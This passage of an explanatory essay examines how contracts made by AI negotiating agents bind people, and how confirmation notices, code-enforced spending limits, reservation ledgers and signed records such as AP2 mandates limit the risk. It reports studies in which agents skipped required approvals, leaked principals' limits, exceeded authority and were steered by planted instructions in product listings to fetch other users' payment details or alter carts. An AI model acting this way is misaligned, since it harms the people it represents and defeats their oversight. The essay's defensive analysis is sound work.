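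The other side starts from how people use these systems. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Greenwood and Stern treat the user as a principal whom the agent binds within its scope of authority, and therefore advise users to define that scope at the outset. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, whose work Gilbert + Tobin summarises, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a promise. If Ana says only "find me a good photographer", it is hard to claim that she intended a specific price. Agency law, however, has always dealt with principals who didn't know the terms in advance. Scholz proposes treating algorithms as "constructive agents", meaning agents only for making contracts, with no legal personality.

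Oliver, a commentator also cited by Gilbert + Tobin, thinks both camps make this too hard. On this view, someone who sets up an AI system to make contracts is offering to accept whatever terms it negotiates. Courts then don't need to work out what a program believed or intended, which would be slow and expensive. The drawback is that Ana is bound by almost any terms her agent accepts.

Ana is probably bound to the $900 booking under all of the theories. The choice of theory matters more when the terms are strange. Suppose Ana's agent agrees to pay Ben $9,000. Under agency law, Ana can argue that no photographer could reasonably have thought the agent had authority to agree to that. Under the tool theory, she has to rely on the law of mistake, and a court may have to ask what Ben knew when no human on his side was watching.

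Singapore's courts faced a version of this question after a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform. Trading programs made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that human traders would have recognised the price as a mistake. The courts looked instead at what the programmer had known, because the programs were deterministic and did exactly what their code specified. This approach is hard to apply to a language model because no programmer chose the sentence that closed the deal.

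Another answer is to make the agent's company the party to the contract. In Delaware, a public-private partnership is developing a legal form in which an AI agent runs a company's daily affairs and the company takes on obligations in its own name. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's human or corporate owner would be shielded from its debts, unless the owner fails to capitalise it or uses it for fraud or other wilful wrongdoing. If Ana's agent ran such a company, Ben would want to know whether the company had enough money to meet its obligations to him.

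### Moving the moment

Ana and Ben don't need to wait for these debates to end, because contract law lets people decide when they become bound. Lawyers have long marked drafts "subject to contract" so that an agreement in principle isn't enforceable until both sides sign. In the US, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) provides that a statement of willingness to deal is not an offer if the person receiving it knows, or has reason to know, that the speaker must still give further assent. So if Ben's agent knows that Ana must still confirm, her agent's "agreed" does not close the deal.

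Ben's side therefore has to receive notice of the condition before the agents agree on terms. A setting in Ana's app, such as "always ask me first", does not count as notice to Ben. If her agent skips the question, or she has turned the setting off and forgotten, Ben sees an ordinary acceptance. Ben's agent should carry its own notice for the same reason.

A useful notice says exactly what counts as approval, not just that a human will review the deal. It might read: "This agent can negotiate but cannot accept. Nothing binds either side until Ana and Ben have each approved the same full terms on the booking page. No message or payment from an agent counts as approval." Without the booking page, Ben's agent could take "Ana is happy with that" for her approval. Without the reference to the full terms, Ana might approve $900 while Ben approves $900 plus travel. The notice mentions payment because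 courts may treat performance as a sign that the parties consider themselves bound. If Ana's agent sends the $300 deposit on Sunday, she has a weaker case on Monday that she isn't bound, so the deposit should also wait until both have approved. The notice should also include an expiry time, so that Ben knows when he can offer the day to someone else.

Leaving the wording of a confirmation condition to the agents is risky. The car dealer's chatbot told its customer that the $1 sale was a legally binding offer, and a language model that can be persuaded to say that can also be persuaded to waive a confirmation. Instead, a platform can attach fixed text to every conversation, or write the condition into rules that both people accept when they join. UNCITRAL's model law would support either arrangement. Its guide mentions platform rules as a place to agree on attribution, and accepts that a contractual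 requirement of human involvement can be a valid reason to deny an automated act legal effect. Greenwood and Stern suggest a shared library of standard terms that both people and software can read, like the Creative Commons licences for copyrighted work. Such a library could include a "subject to confirmation" term.

The notice is even more reliable if the agent has no technical means of accepting. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Riedl (2025) uses agency law to identify what could go wrong, then turns to software architecture for solutions, which he considers arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents. In this case, the booking page would accept an approval only from Ana's own login. A court would have less to interpret, because the record would show no approval from her.

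European law may soon require some of this. The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. According to Legal 500, Article 26 would make providers of contracting agents ask consumers on first use whether they want to approve every contract, only those that meet certain criteria (such as a price above a set amount), or none. Consumers could change this setting at any time. If the provider earns a commission on a deal or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and get approval whatever the setting, which partly addresses Proskauer's worry about developers.

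The proposal covers agents that traders supply to consumers, so it would protect Ana but not Ben, who uses his agent for business. Requiring the provider to ask Ana would not by itself stop Ben from holding her to the deal if the provider forgot, so she would still need the notice. Some consumer laws also let a buyer withdraw for a while after the contract is made, but the contract is already binding by then.

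### A contract built to bind without confirmation

Two companies took the opposite approach in June 2026. ClawBank provides companies, bank accounts and wallets for AI agents, and Shodai turns agreements into software that tracks what each side has to do. They announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract by themselves, according to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said it was not a scripted demonstration and that he gave the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents agreed on a deal for a logo, with one milestone.

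According to the companies, the agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, then signed through an ordinary e-signature service. They linked the signed document to a smart contract, a program that carries out terms automatically. The combination of readable legal text and code is called a Ricardian contract, after a 1996 payment system by Ian Grigg. The companies don't mention anyone approving the terms.

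This design has advantages. The signature fixes the moment the deal binds, and the agents can't later disagree about which text they signed. Since each agent acts through a company, it is also fairly clear who owes what. Under section 14 of UETA, the contract would not be invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

But nothing in the design would have stopped an unwanted deal. If the buyer had needed the logo in a format that nobody mentioned, the agents would have signed without it, and the software would have carried out the incomplete terms. Conder's description suggests that one person started both agents, and the goal was so open that it is hard to see what would have counted as the wrong logo. The companies' account is evidence that agents can complete the steps of signing and performing a contract. Ana and Ben, by contrast, want different things from their deal, and each would have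 something to lose if it were signed before they had read it.

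## What do spending and authority limits stop?

Ana and Ben can both be bound by terms that neither has read, so it matters a lot how far each agent can go before a person checks. A spending or authority limit sets that point in advance and can stop an agent that goes past it. It does much less to prevent deals that Ana's agent is allowed to make but that she would not want.

### Kinds of limit

Employers have long put limits on what staff can spend or sign for, and most of the same types work for agents.

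| Limit | Example for Ana's agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per deal | No booking above $800 | Several bad bookings at $800 |
| Cumulative | No more than $3,000 for the whole event | Spending the $3,000 on the wrong things |
| Rate | No more than $1,000 a day | A slow series of bad payments |
| Counterparty | Only suppliers on Ana's list | A bad deal with a listed supplier |
| Category | Only photography, food, flowers and music | The wrong photographer |
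| Expiry | No new commitments after 10 June | Any mistake before that date |
| "Ask me first" band | Up to $600 alone, $600 to $800 with her approval | Ana approves without reading |

A per-deal limit is the easiest to set, but it doesn't stop an agent from making the same mistake many times. A cumulative limit caps the total loss but doesn't slow it down. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented company whose purchasing agent may spend $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. Five bad payments could use up the month's allowance in a minute. A rate limit of $5,000 a day would spread the same loss over five days and give someone a chance to notice it. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), which describes a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, raises a similar problem with limits on the hours when an agent may spend. An agent can queue its requests and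 spend the rest of the day's budget within seconds of the window opening.

A cumulative limit also has to stop spending once the total reaches it. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes a software executive who gave an agent a prepaid wallet to cover its model fees. Whenever the balance hit zero, the wallet charged his card another $1,000. That amount looked like a spending limit but only set the size of each refill, and over one weekend the agent used up a refill and started on the next.

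The "ask me first" band lies between what an agent may accept alone and what it may never accept. In one of Liu's scenarios, a simulated principal called Ethan owes a hospital $5,450. His agent may settle for up to $2,650 without asking, must ask before agreeing to anything between that and $3,600, and may never go higher. This lets small decisions go through quickly and saves Ethan's attention for the expensive ones, as long as he reads the approval prompts.

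Limits can also combine in ways the user doesn't expect. In Wang's protocol, a payment needs to satisfy only one of the user's active policies, so the loosest one sets the limit. If Ana sets an $800 limit for photographers but has forgotten an older policy that allows $1,500 for any event supplier, her agent can still pay a photographer $900.

### Enforcing a limit outside the model

The simplest way to set a limit is to write it in the agent's instructions, but Liu's agents sometimes skipped approvals that their instructions required. Written limits are unreliable partly because a language model receives the other side's messages as text, just like its own instructions. In one of Liu's tests, the counterparty's message contained a planted instruction, such as a supposed compliance check that required the customer's passport number. Agents complied in 5% to 57% of these negotiations, depending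 on the model.

Planted instructions can't sway code that only compares 900 with 800, but the comparison protects the money only if the agent has no other route to it. Wang sets out what that takes for a cryptocurrency wallet:

- The agent can't sign a payment. It can only send a request to a separate process that holds the keys.
- That process reads the amount and the recipient from the transaction it is about to sign. If it relied on the agent's description, an agent could declare $80 and submit $800.
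- The process keeps the limits and running totals in storage that the agent can't write to.
- Any change to the limits needs the owner's own signature.

Wang says the guarantee no longer holds if the agent can reach the signing functions directly. The same applies outside cryptocurrency. If Ana's agent can use the card details saved in her browser, a limit in the agent's settings does not restrict what it can spend.

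Wang hopes that the protocol will block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. These are targets for a future evaluation.

### Reserving the money before accepting

A correct check can still fail when an agent runs several negotiations at once. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, offer a rule for this as part of Talea, a design for keeping shared records of deals between businesses. An agent may accept an offer only if:

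money already committed + money reserved for pending deals + the offer's maximum exposure ≤ the budget

An offer's maximum exposure is the most it could cost. Suppose Ana has a separate budget of $1,000 for flowers and music, and her agent receives offers of $600 each from a florist and a band at the same moment. The result depends on whether the software checks the budget and reserves the money in one step or two.

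| Event | Check and reservation as separate steps | Check and reservation as one step |
|---|---|---|
| The florist's offer reaches the budget check | $0 reserved, so $600 fits | $0 reserved, so $600 fits, and the software reserves it |
| The band's offer reaches the budget check | Still $0 reserved, so $600 fits | $600 reserved, so the total would be $1,200, and the software rejects the offer |
| The agent accepts | Both offers, for $1,200 | The florist's offer, for $600 |

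In the separate-steps column, both checks were correct when they ran. The mistake happened because the second request could read the balance after the first request was checked but before its amount was reserved. Databases can prevent this by handling the check and the reservation as one transaction that nothing else can interrupt.

The exposure may be higher than the quoted price. If Ben charges $900 plus $150 for travel, the exposure is $1,050. If he charges $900 plus travel at cost, the offer has no maximum, and in Eberhardt and Habiba's design the software won't accept it without a person's approval. The rule also catches some mismatched terms. Ana's original $1,000 limit would have blocked the $1,050 booking that her agent mistook for a $900 one, if the software had read the travel charge in Ben's written offer instead of relying on her agent's summary.

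A missing reply is harder to handle. Say Ana's agent accepts the florist's offer, reserves $600, and hears nothing before the deadline. The florist may have confirmed in a message that got lost. If the software releases the $600, the agent can book the band. Ana will then owe $1,200 if the florist's confirmation turns up. Eberhardt and Habiba's design therefore keeps the money reserved until the seller's side either confirms the deal or closes it. They tested the logic with a small model that explores the possible orders of events across two deals. With every control in place, it found no violation in any of its three configurations. When they removed the budget check, the buyer could overcommit, and when they released the money at the deadline, a confirmed deal could lose the money set aside for it. They have specified the budget controls but not yet built them.

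Sellers can use the same arithmetic for things other than money. In Eberhardt and Habiba's example, hotels confirm a booking only if the rooms already allocated plus the rooms requested stay within capacity. Ben can take only one job on 14 June, so software with this rule would reject a second booking for that day. The rule would also have stopped the agent in BazaarBench that promised one tablet to two buyers. But it works only if every booking goes through the same record. If Ben takes a job for 14 June by phone and writes it in a paper diary, the software will count the day as free. Similarly, if Ana buys some flowers herself with another card, the software will miss that spending.

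### A permission that works once

A reservation protects the budget when an agent accepts an offer, but the payment that follows could still differ from the one that the software checked. Blackburn and colleagues cover both stages. They are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, and they illustrate it with a scenario rather than a trial. In that scenario, a finance director named Jane lets a purchasing agent buy from approved cloud-services vendors, within the limits of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. When the agent wants to pay an invoice for $3,800, the protocol works as follows:

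1. Software records the exact payment, including the payee, the destination account and the amount, and calculates a short code from these details. Any change to them produces a different code.
2. It checks the agent's current authority and reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance.
3. It issues a credential that is valid for this payment only, works once, and expires within seconds or minutes.
4. The payment system recalculates the code from the instruction it is about to send. It goes ahead only if the codes match, and the credential is then used up.

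Later in the month, only $5,000 of the allowance remains and two requests for $4,000 arrive together. The reservation ledger handles them one after the other, so only one goes through. Eberhardt and Habiba's rule gives the same protection. The one-time credential also protects against changes after approval. If someone swaps the vendor's bank account, the code no longer matches and the process has to start again.

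The protocol also deals with Ana's double deposit, which a spending limit alone would miss because two payments of $300 fit under $800. If the connection drops after a payment may have gone out, the software has to check whether it did before sending anything else. A repeated request then returns the earlier result instead of making a second payment.

A $50,000 purchase from a new vendor is outside the agent's limits, so Jane and a second person have to approve it. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits.

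Blackburn and colleagues also list what the protocol can't prevent. An authorised person may believe a fraudulent invoice, people who satisfy the rules may collude, and an official source may supply wrong data. If a payment can't be reversed, finding out afterwards may not help.

### When the limit changes during the talks

Reid and colleagues give an example in which a limit is corrected but the agent keeps using the old one. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Server maintenance stretches the talks over several days. Partway through, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000, and the company has to turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

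Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before the final deal, and that the marketplace offer a cooling-off period. Both involve a person again. It takes less effort to have code check the limit again at the moment of acceptance, using the company's own system rather than the agent's memory. In Talea's design, the software that reserves the money also checks the agent's current authority and keeps a receipt showing which version of the limits applied. If Ana cuts her limit at almost the same moment as her agent accepts an offer, the receipt shows which came first. The software rejects the offer if the cut came first, and otherwise the deal stands.

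Looking up the current limit every time can be slow or expensive, so Blackburn and colleagues let routine payments use a recent copy and require a live check for risky ones, such as a large payment or one to a new payee. They acknowledge that a routine payment may then be checked against an outdated limit. For example, if the copy can be up to ten minutes old, a limit that Ana lowered five minutes ago may not yet apply.

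The check needs to come before the acceptance as well as the payment, because blocking the payment doesn't cancel a contract made under the agent's apparent authority. Lowering a limit doesn't undo existing commitments either. If Ana has already committed $900 when she cuts her budget to $800, the reservation rule will reject new deals, but she will still owe the $900. Wang notes that freezing an agent stops new signatures but can't recall payments the agent has already sent.

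### What a guard changed in practice

Liu's benchmark, built at Stanford University, gives the best evidence on how agents handle limits and what a code check adds. Its 1,764 scenarios combine each of 252 situations with seven counterparty tactics. The situations include refunds, medical bills, salaries and second-hand sales. The scripted counterparty opens with a poor offer, concedes a fixed share of the remaining gap each time the agent refuses, and accepts any proposal within its own limit. A simulated principal answers the agent's questions at once and always approves an offer that meets the current limit. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

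The 17 models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Across 1,435 of the scenarios they reached 13,755 agreements, including the 48% that breached a duty. When the principal had tightened the limit during the talks, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the current one, and 15% in all were worse than the current limit. Most agents followed the change, but about one in seven of these agreements would have left someone like Ana with terms she had already ruled out. A simple rule-based program never exceeded its authority and reached the right outcome without a breach in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model. The program had somewhat of an advantage, because Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were made.

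Liu then tried three remedies on one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-9B. Two were longer instructions, and the third was a code guard on the steps that bind the principal.

| | Ordinary instructions | Checklist of duties | Stricter loyalty instructions | Code guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 59% | 55% | 26% | 54% |
| Acted without required approval | 12% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Accepted terms worse than the limit | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
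| Revealed something confidential | 54% | 49% | 35% | 57% |
| Right outcome with no breach | 30% | 30% | 23% | 33% |

The code guard, which takes only a few lines, prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements and blocked few deals. The stricter loyalty instructions were almost as effective at preventing unauthorised agreements, but the agent then closed fewer than half as many deals.

Yet the guard raised the overall success rate by only three percentage points, which could be chance. The gain was small because a negotiation counts as a success only if the agent reveals nothing it should have kept private, and the guard doesn't check messages. The guarded agent leaked private information in 57% of negotiations (see the confidentiality row), so it could have succeeded in at most 43%, and it succeeded in 33%.

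These results come from a single model of modest size. Liu didn't test frontier models, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which would probably need a guard less often. The scenarios are also synthetic and in English, and each model played each one once. Real principals take longer to answer than Liu's simulated one, so asking would delay a deal more for Ana than it did in the tests. But the guard's main effect should carry over, because comparing two numbers doesn't depend on how clever the agent is.

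### Limits that people can already get

By late 2026, Ana could get several of these limits from companies she already deals with. According to CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, Visa's card scheme lets shoppers set spending limits and a list of approved merchants, and in its early rollout also asks them to approve each purchase. Mastercard's scheme gives each agent its own token, a stand-in for the card number, which the shopper can restrict when setting it up, for instance to groceries with a monthly cap. The token can also be for a single use or a limited time, and the shopper isn't prompted at each payment.

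Shops, payment processors and cloud companies are adding their own limits on agent payments. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Walmart announced "Agent Profiles" in October, to launch in November, with spending limits and approval before an agent completes a purchase. The payments processor FIS has called for virtual cards for individual agents, with built-in limits and lists of allowed merchants. Amazon's cloud business has added budget and time controls to agent payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

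Some companies set the limit at zero. Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money, and that Schwab stops a double-digit number of attempts each week. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes how retailers choose whether to let agents in. Many customers may welcome the caution. Mastercard cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries in which most were open to help from a shopping agent, but far fewer would let one complete a purchase.

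These limits would still leave Ana with two gaps. They mostly apply when money moves, so they may come too late to stop her agent from hiring a photographer who takes bookings by message and sends an invoice later. Each limit is also separate. If her agent has a card token with a $1,000 cap, a store profile with a $500 cap and a wallet with $300 in it, it can spend $1,800 without giving any of the three companies a reason to object.

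### What limits miss

The largest gap in these limits is that they allow bad deals that fall within them. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The agent in Project Deal that bought a man the snowboard he already owned kept to its budget. Ana's booking without the unedited files would pass every limit in the first table, including the list of approved suppliers. She could have software check that the files are included before accepting a deal, but she would have to think of that condition in advance, and if she had, her agent would probably have asked for the files.

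Limits also don't stop an agent from disclosing private information, and they can make disclosure more likely, because an agent that follows a limit written in its instructions has the number and can reveal it. In 16 of the 17 models that Liu tested, agents stated the principal's limit more often than they broke it. If code enforces the limit instead, the agent might not need the exact figure, and Ana could give it a lower target. The drawback, I expect, is that the agent would turn down some deals and the code would reject others late. Repeated rejections just above $800 would also let Ben's agent work out roughly where the limit is.

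Per-payment limits don't stop split purchases. An agent with a cap of $800 per deal can buy a $1,500 package as two bookings of $750, perhaps without intending to evade the cap. Such caps also do little to limit spending made up of very small payments. The EconoTimes article describes a study that counted about 137 million payments on Base, a blockchain network, totaling $44 million, or about 32 cents each on average. The researchers also found that such totals are poor evidence that anyone delivered a service.

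A cumulative cap limits total spending but doesn't ensure that the purchases achieve their purpose. TinyFish, a company that works on AI agents, gives the example of a team trip with a budget of $10,000. The agent splits the trip into separate charges for flights, hotels and ground transport, and the card company receives only the individual charges. If the flights cost $9,500, every payment is within the budget, but too little is left for hotels. The airline in Eberhardt and Habiba's example could have a similar problem. It needs 300 hotel rooms and has 200,000 dirhams, and it books 120 rooms for 72,000 and 100 for 58,000. If the third hotel then turns it down, the airline has kept to its budget but still needs 80 more rooms.

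A spending limit doesn't stop promises that cost nothing on the day. Ana's agent might agree that Ben can use the guests' pictures in his advertising, or that he will also photograph her next event. Software can limit promises that it can count, such as Ben's dates, and refuse the rest. In Talea's design, an offer goes to a person if it has a term that the agreed form can't interpret. That helps only if promises made outside the form don't bind anyone, so Ana has a reason to use the kind of notice that makes the booking page the only place to accept.

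### What limits cost

Every limit blocks some good deals. If Ben offers the unedited files and an extra hour for $820, Ana would probably say yes, but a fixed limit of $800 blocks the deal. An "ask me first" band avoids this but takes some of her time. In Liu's trial, the guard reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by five points, but the average value of the results for the principal rose slightly, so some of the lost deals were presumably not worth making.

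Reservations also tie up the buyer's money. While Ana waits for the florist to answer, she can't spend the reserved $600 and the band goes to another customer, even if the florist never meant to confirm. A shorter deadline for the seller's answer would help, but the buyer would still have to wait.

Setting limits also takes effort. Wang's protocol has eight checks, covering the amount, the hours, the recipient, the payment network, the payment method, the first payment, the remaining balance and the running totals. A finance department can maintain such rules, but Ana, who is hiring one photographer, is likely to set a single number and leave the rest at the app maker's defaults.

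That limit will probably rise over time, because Ana will raise it when it blocks a good deal but has no occasion to lower it until something goes wrong. Wang requires the owner to confirm any increase with a fingerprint or face scan, which stops the agent from raising its own budget. The scan does less to restrain Ana, who will be holding the phone and wants the booking to go through. It may work better to approve the single $820 deal and leave the limit at $800, as Jane's company does with its $50,000 purchase, or to let any increase expire after the event.

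## What does a shared signed record prove?

A spending limit caps how much Ana's agent can agree to spend, but it doesn't show what the agent agreed to. Ben's agent may have recorded different terms. A *signed record* is one exact text of the terms, cryptographically signed for both sides, so Ana and Ben don't have to rely on two separate accounts of the conversation.

### Hashes and digital signatures

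A *hash* is a short code that software calculates from a text or file. The checksum in the file-copying example works similarly, but a cryptographic hash also has to work when people try to fool it. SHA-256, a widely used method, returns 64 characters whether the text is one line or a whole book. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash, so Ana and Ben can compare two long records by comparing their hashes.

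Anyone can calculate a hash, so it doesn't show who agreed to the text. A *digital signature* adds that information. Ben's software creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign a text, it combines the text's hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the text. If someone changes $900 to $950 after Ben's software signs, the check fails. Ana can't move Ben's signature to a different text, because the signature depends on the hash of the original.

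A public key is only a number, so something has to connect it to Ben, such as his account on a booking platform or a credential from his bank. If that connection is wrong, a valid signature proves nothing about Ben.

### One booking, record by record

Suppose Ana and Ben use a platform that gives both agents the same booking form. The deal could then go through these steps:

1. Ben's agent fills in the date, the hours, the price, the travel charge, the total, the deposit, the files and the time by which Ana must answer.
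2. Software rewrites the form in one standard byte format.
3. Software calculates the hash, which might begin 4c1e.
4. Ben's software signs the form and sends it to Ana's software as an offer.
5. Ana's software signs an acceptance that names offer 4c1e. The acceptance is also a text, so it has its own hash, perhaps 9b07.
6. Ben's software checks that 14 June is still free, then signs a confirmation that names acceptance 9b07.

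The byte format in step 2 matters because two programs may write the same terms in different orders, such as hours before price or price before hours, and the hashes would then differ. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for buying through AI agents, prescribes a format that fixes details such as the order of the fields. This helps because a signed purchase may pass through several companies' systems, each of which may rearrange the data, and someone may need to check the signatures months later.

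The confirmation in step 6 is useful because Ben's agent may have offered 14 June to several people. It protects Ben only if the platform states in its notice that nothing binds either side until he confirms.

Now take the case where Ben's agent adds $150 for travel and Ana's agent believes that $900 is the whole price. Each side's software fills in the form from its own agent's understanding:

| | Ana's version | Ben's version |
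|---|---|---|
| Hours | 6 | 6 |
| Price | $900 | $900 |
| Travel | $0 | $150 |
| Total | $900 | $1,050 |
| Start of the hash | 4c1e | b72f |

Ben has signed b72f. If Ana's software accepts 4c1e, it accepts a text that Ben never signed, so no deal forms. The mismatch appears before anyone pays, and the agents can go back and settle the travel charge.

This works only if Ana's software builds its own version of the record or compares Ben's fields with what her agent understood. If it copies the hash from Ben's offer and signs it, the hashes match and Ana has accepted $1,050. The signature would then make it harder for her to argue that she agreed to $900.

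The record handles a phantom agreement more simply. Ben's agent has written that $900 would be fine but hasn't signed an offer, so Ben's signature is missing even if Ana's software has signed something. The platform can show "booked" only when it holds the complete chain, whatever Ana's agent reports.

### The airline and the three hotels

In November 2026, Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM, who designed Talea, worked through a similar chain for deals between businesses. One requirement is that every response identify the exact version it answers, so an acceptance of the second offer can't pass for an acceptance of the third. Approvals work the same way. If a company's compliance team checks an offer and the supplier then changes the terms, the old check doesn't cover the new offer.

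Talea carries these records over the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Eberhardt and Habiba found that the protocol already provided most of what they needed, including verifiable identities, signed records and published formats. It lacked a way to control who can read a record and what an agent may put in one. Most posts on a social network are meant to be public, but a business wants to hide its other offers from each supplier.

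In one example, an airline needs 300 rooms from three competing hotels. It doesn't want any hotel to learn the others' prices or how many rooms the airline still needs, because a hotel that knows the airline is 80 rooms short late in the evening can raise its price. Each hotel therefore gets a separate record of its own deal with the airline. Only the airline holds all three records, plus a private one that links them.

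Because of confidentiality, each hotel can see only the part of the shared record that covers its own dealings with the airline. That gives it the same evidence as an exchange of signed messages would. The full record might still help the airline, since a later auditor could use it to reconstruct why the airline bought 120 rooms from one hotel and 80 from another. But Eberhardt and Habiba point out that ordinary signed messages and a well-kept log could provide the same evidence.

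This matters little for Ana, because her deal with Ben has only two parties. If she is also talking to two other photographers, she needs three separate records and a private note of how they fit together.

Separate records can still reveal private information. In the example, the airline asks the first hotel to lower its price from 640 to 560 dirhams per room because the second hotel has offered 580. The first hotel never sees the second hotel's offer, but the 560 reflects it. No format check can detect this, since 560 is a valid price. Eberhardt and Habiba suggest that a business could limit how much its counter-offers reveal, have a person set them, or replace bargaining with sealed bids.

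The evidence for Talea is limited. Eberhardt and Habiba built a test version, run by a single operator, that carries agents' messages and tasks. In one exercise, a weather agent restarted and answered a follow-up question using the reconstructed conversation. The commercial controls, including the software that would check authority and sign commitments, exist only as specifications. Eberhardt and Habiba did not measure any benefit from the shared record, but they propose an experiment comparing it with ordinary signed messages.

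### AP2, a signed record for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the same idea to purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2, the published specification, in April 2026. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards for logging in and proving identity (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance's working groups now develop the specification, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the one on payments. The sample code remains in a public repository. Researchers were still testing version 0.2 in September 2026.

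AP2 uses the word *mandate* more narrowly than this discussion has so far, to mean a signed credential that records what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies what it may pay. Each can be *open*, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, covering one exact purchase.

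| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Photography on 14 June, from a supplier on Ana's list | Ben's exact booking: six hours, $900, finished pictures |
| Payment mandate | No more than $1,000 | $900 to Ben for that booking |

Older descriptions of AP2, and some recent papers, refer to intent and cart mandates, which correspond roughly to the open and closed checkout mandates.

If Ana is there to approve the purchase, AP2 works roughly like this:

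1. Ben's booking software signs the complete checkout, which contains the items, the price and any other terms.
2. Ana's agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash of Ben's signed checkout.
3. A separate screen shows Ana the contents and asks for her approval. Only then does anyone sign the mandates.
4. Ana's payment provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
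5. Ben's software checks that the checkout mandate matches the latest checkout it signed, then completes the booking and returns a receipt.

In UCP's version, the checkout mandate contains the whole checkout, including Ben's signature, so the signature on Ana's side also covers Ben's. Ben can't later claim that he quoted $1,050, and Ana can't claim that she approved $800. The checkout mandate and the payment mandate contain the same hash, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different checkout.

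AP2 calls the screen in step 3 the *trusted surface*. It must be non-agentic, meaning that fixed code runs it without a language model. Otherwise the model that misunderstood the price could also write the summary that Ana approves. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists faithful display as a security requirement that each deployment must meet, so Ana still depends on whoever built the screen.

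Ana can also authorise a purchase before going to bed. She approves the open mandates, which name her agent's public key, on the trusted surface. When the agent finds Ben, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. Ben's software and the payment companies then check the purchase against the conditions in the open mandates, without relying on the agent's account of what Ana wanted.

But if Ana later cuts her budget to $800, the signed mandate still allows $1,000 until it expires or her payment provider blocks it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

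### What the signatures leave open

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed a particular text, but the signer may not be Ana. UCP lets a trusted company sign mandates for her with its own key once she has consented. Ben then has proof that the company vouches for her consent, but he has to trust that its software asked her.

The signature also doesn't show that both sides read the text the same way. As Eberhardt and Habiba put it, "Identical records do not ensure identical interpretations." Suppose the form has a field for delivery, and both agents enter 28 June. Ana expects to download all the finished pictures that day. Ben plans to send a preview gallery then and finish the rest in July. Both copies have the same hash, so comparing them reveals no mismatch.

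A more precise form would help, for example by defining delivery as the date when the buyer can download every picture in the booking. Eberhardt and Habiba suggest testing such definitions by giving the same example deals to two independently written programs and checking that both work out the same obligations. This is feasible for hotel rooms, where the parties can define units, cancellation charges and rounding, but a pleasant photographer or a relaxed style is harder to define.

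Clear terms may also not be what Ana wants. If nobody mentions the unedited files, both sides sign a record that leaves them out. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of conditions, so a developer could write one requiring a booking to include unedited files. But Ana would have to ask for that condition, and Ben's software would have to support it.

False statements can also carry valid signatures. Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that an organisation that controls its own software can sign a false claim or refuse to perform. In BazaarBench, the simulated second-hand market, some sellers completed deals for items they didn't have. Signatures on those deals would have helped the buyers afterwards, but wouldn't have got them the goods.

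### Steering the agent before anyone signs

A seller can also influence which purchase the agent proposes. In an early study, *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) asked an AP2-style agent to find basketball shoes. When they planted an instruction in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, which it never did without the instruction. The mandates remained valid throughout. Ten trials of one task with one model can't show how widespread the weakness is.

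The larger test came in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran AP2's own sample software with invented users and a dishonest seller who controlled only the text of a product listing. They tried three kinds of attack on the small Gemini models that the samples use:

| What the seller's text does | Success rate | Can fixed code detect it? |
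|---|---|---|
| Gets the agent to fetch another user's payment details | 90% of 50 trials | Yes, the request names the wrong account |
| Gets the agent to alter the cart | 56% of 50 trials | Yes, the cart differs from the listing |
| Makes a factual claim that favours a dearer product | 73% of 90 trials | No, the cart matches the listing |

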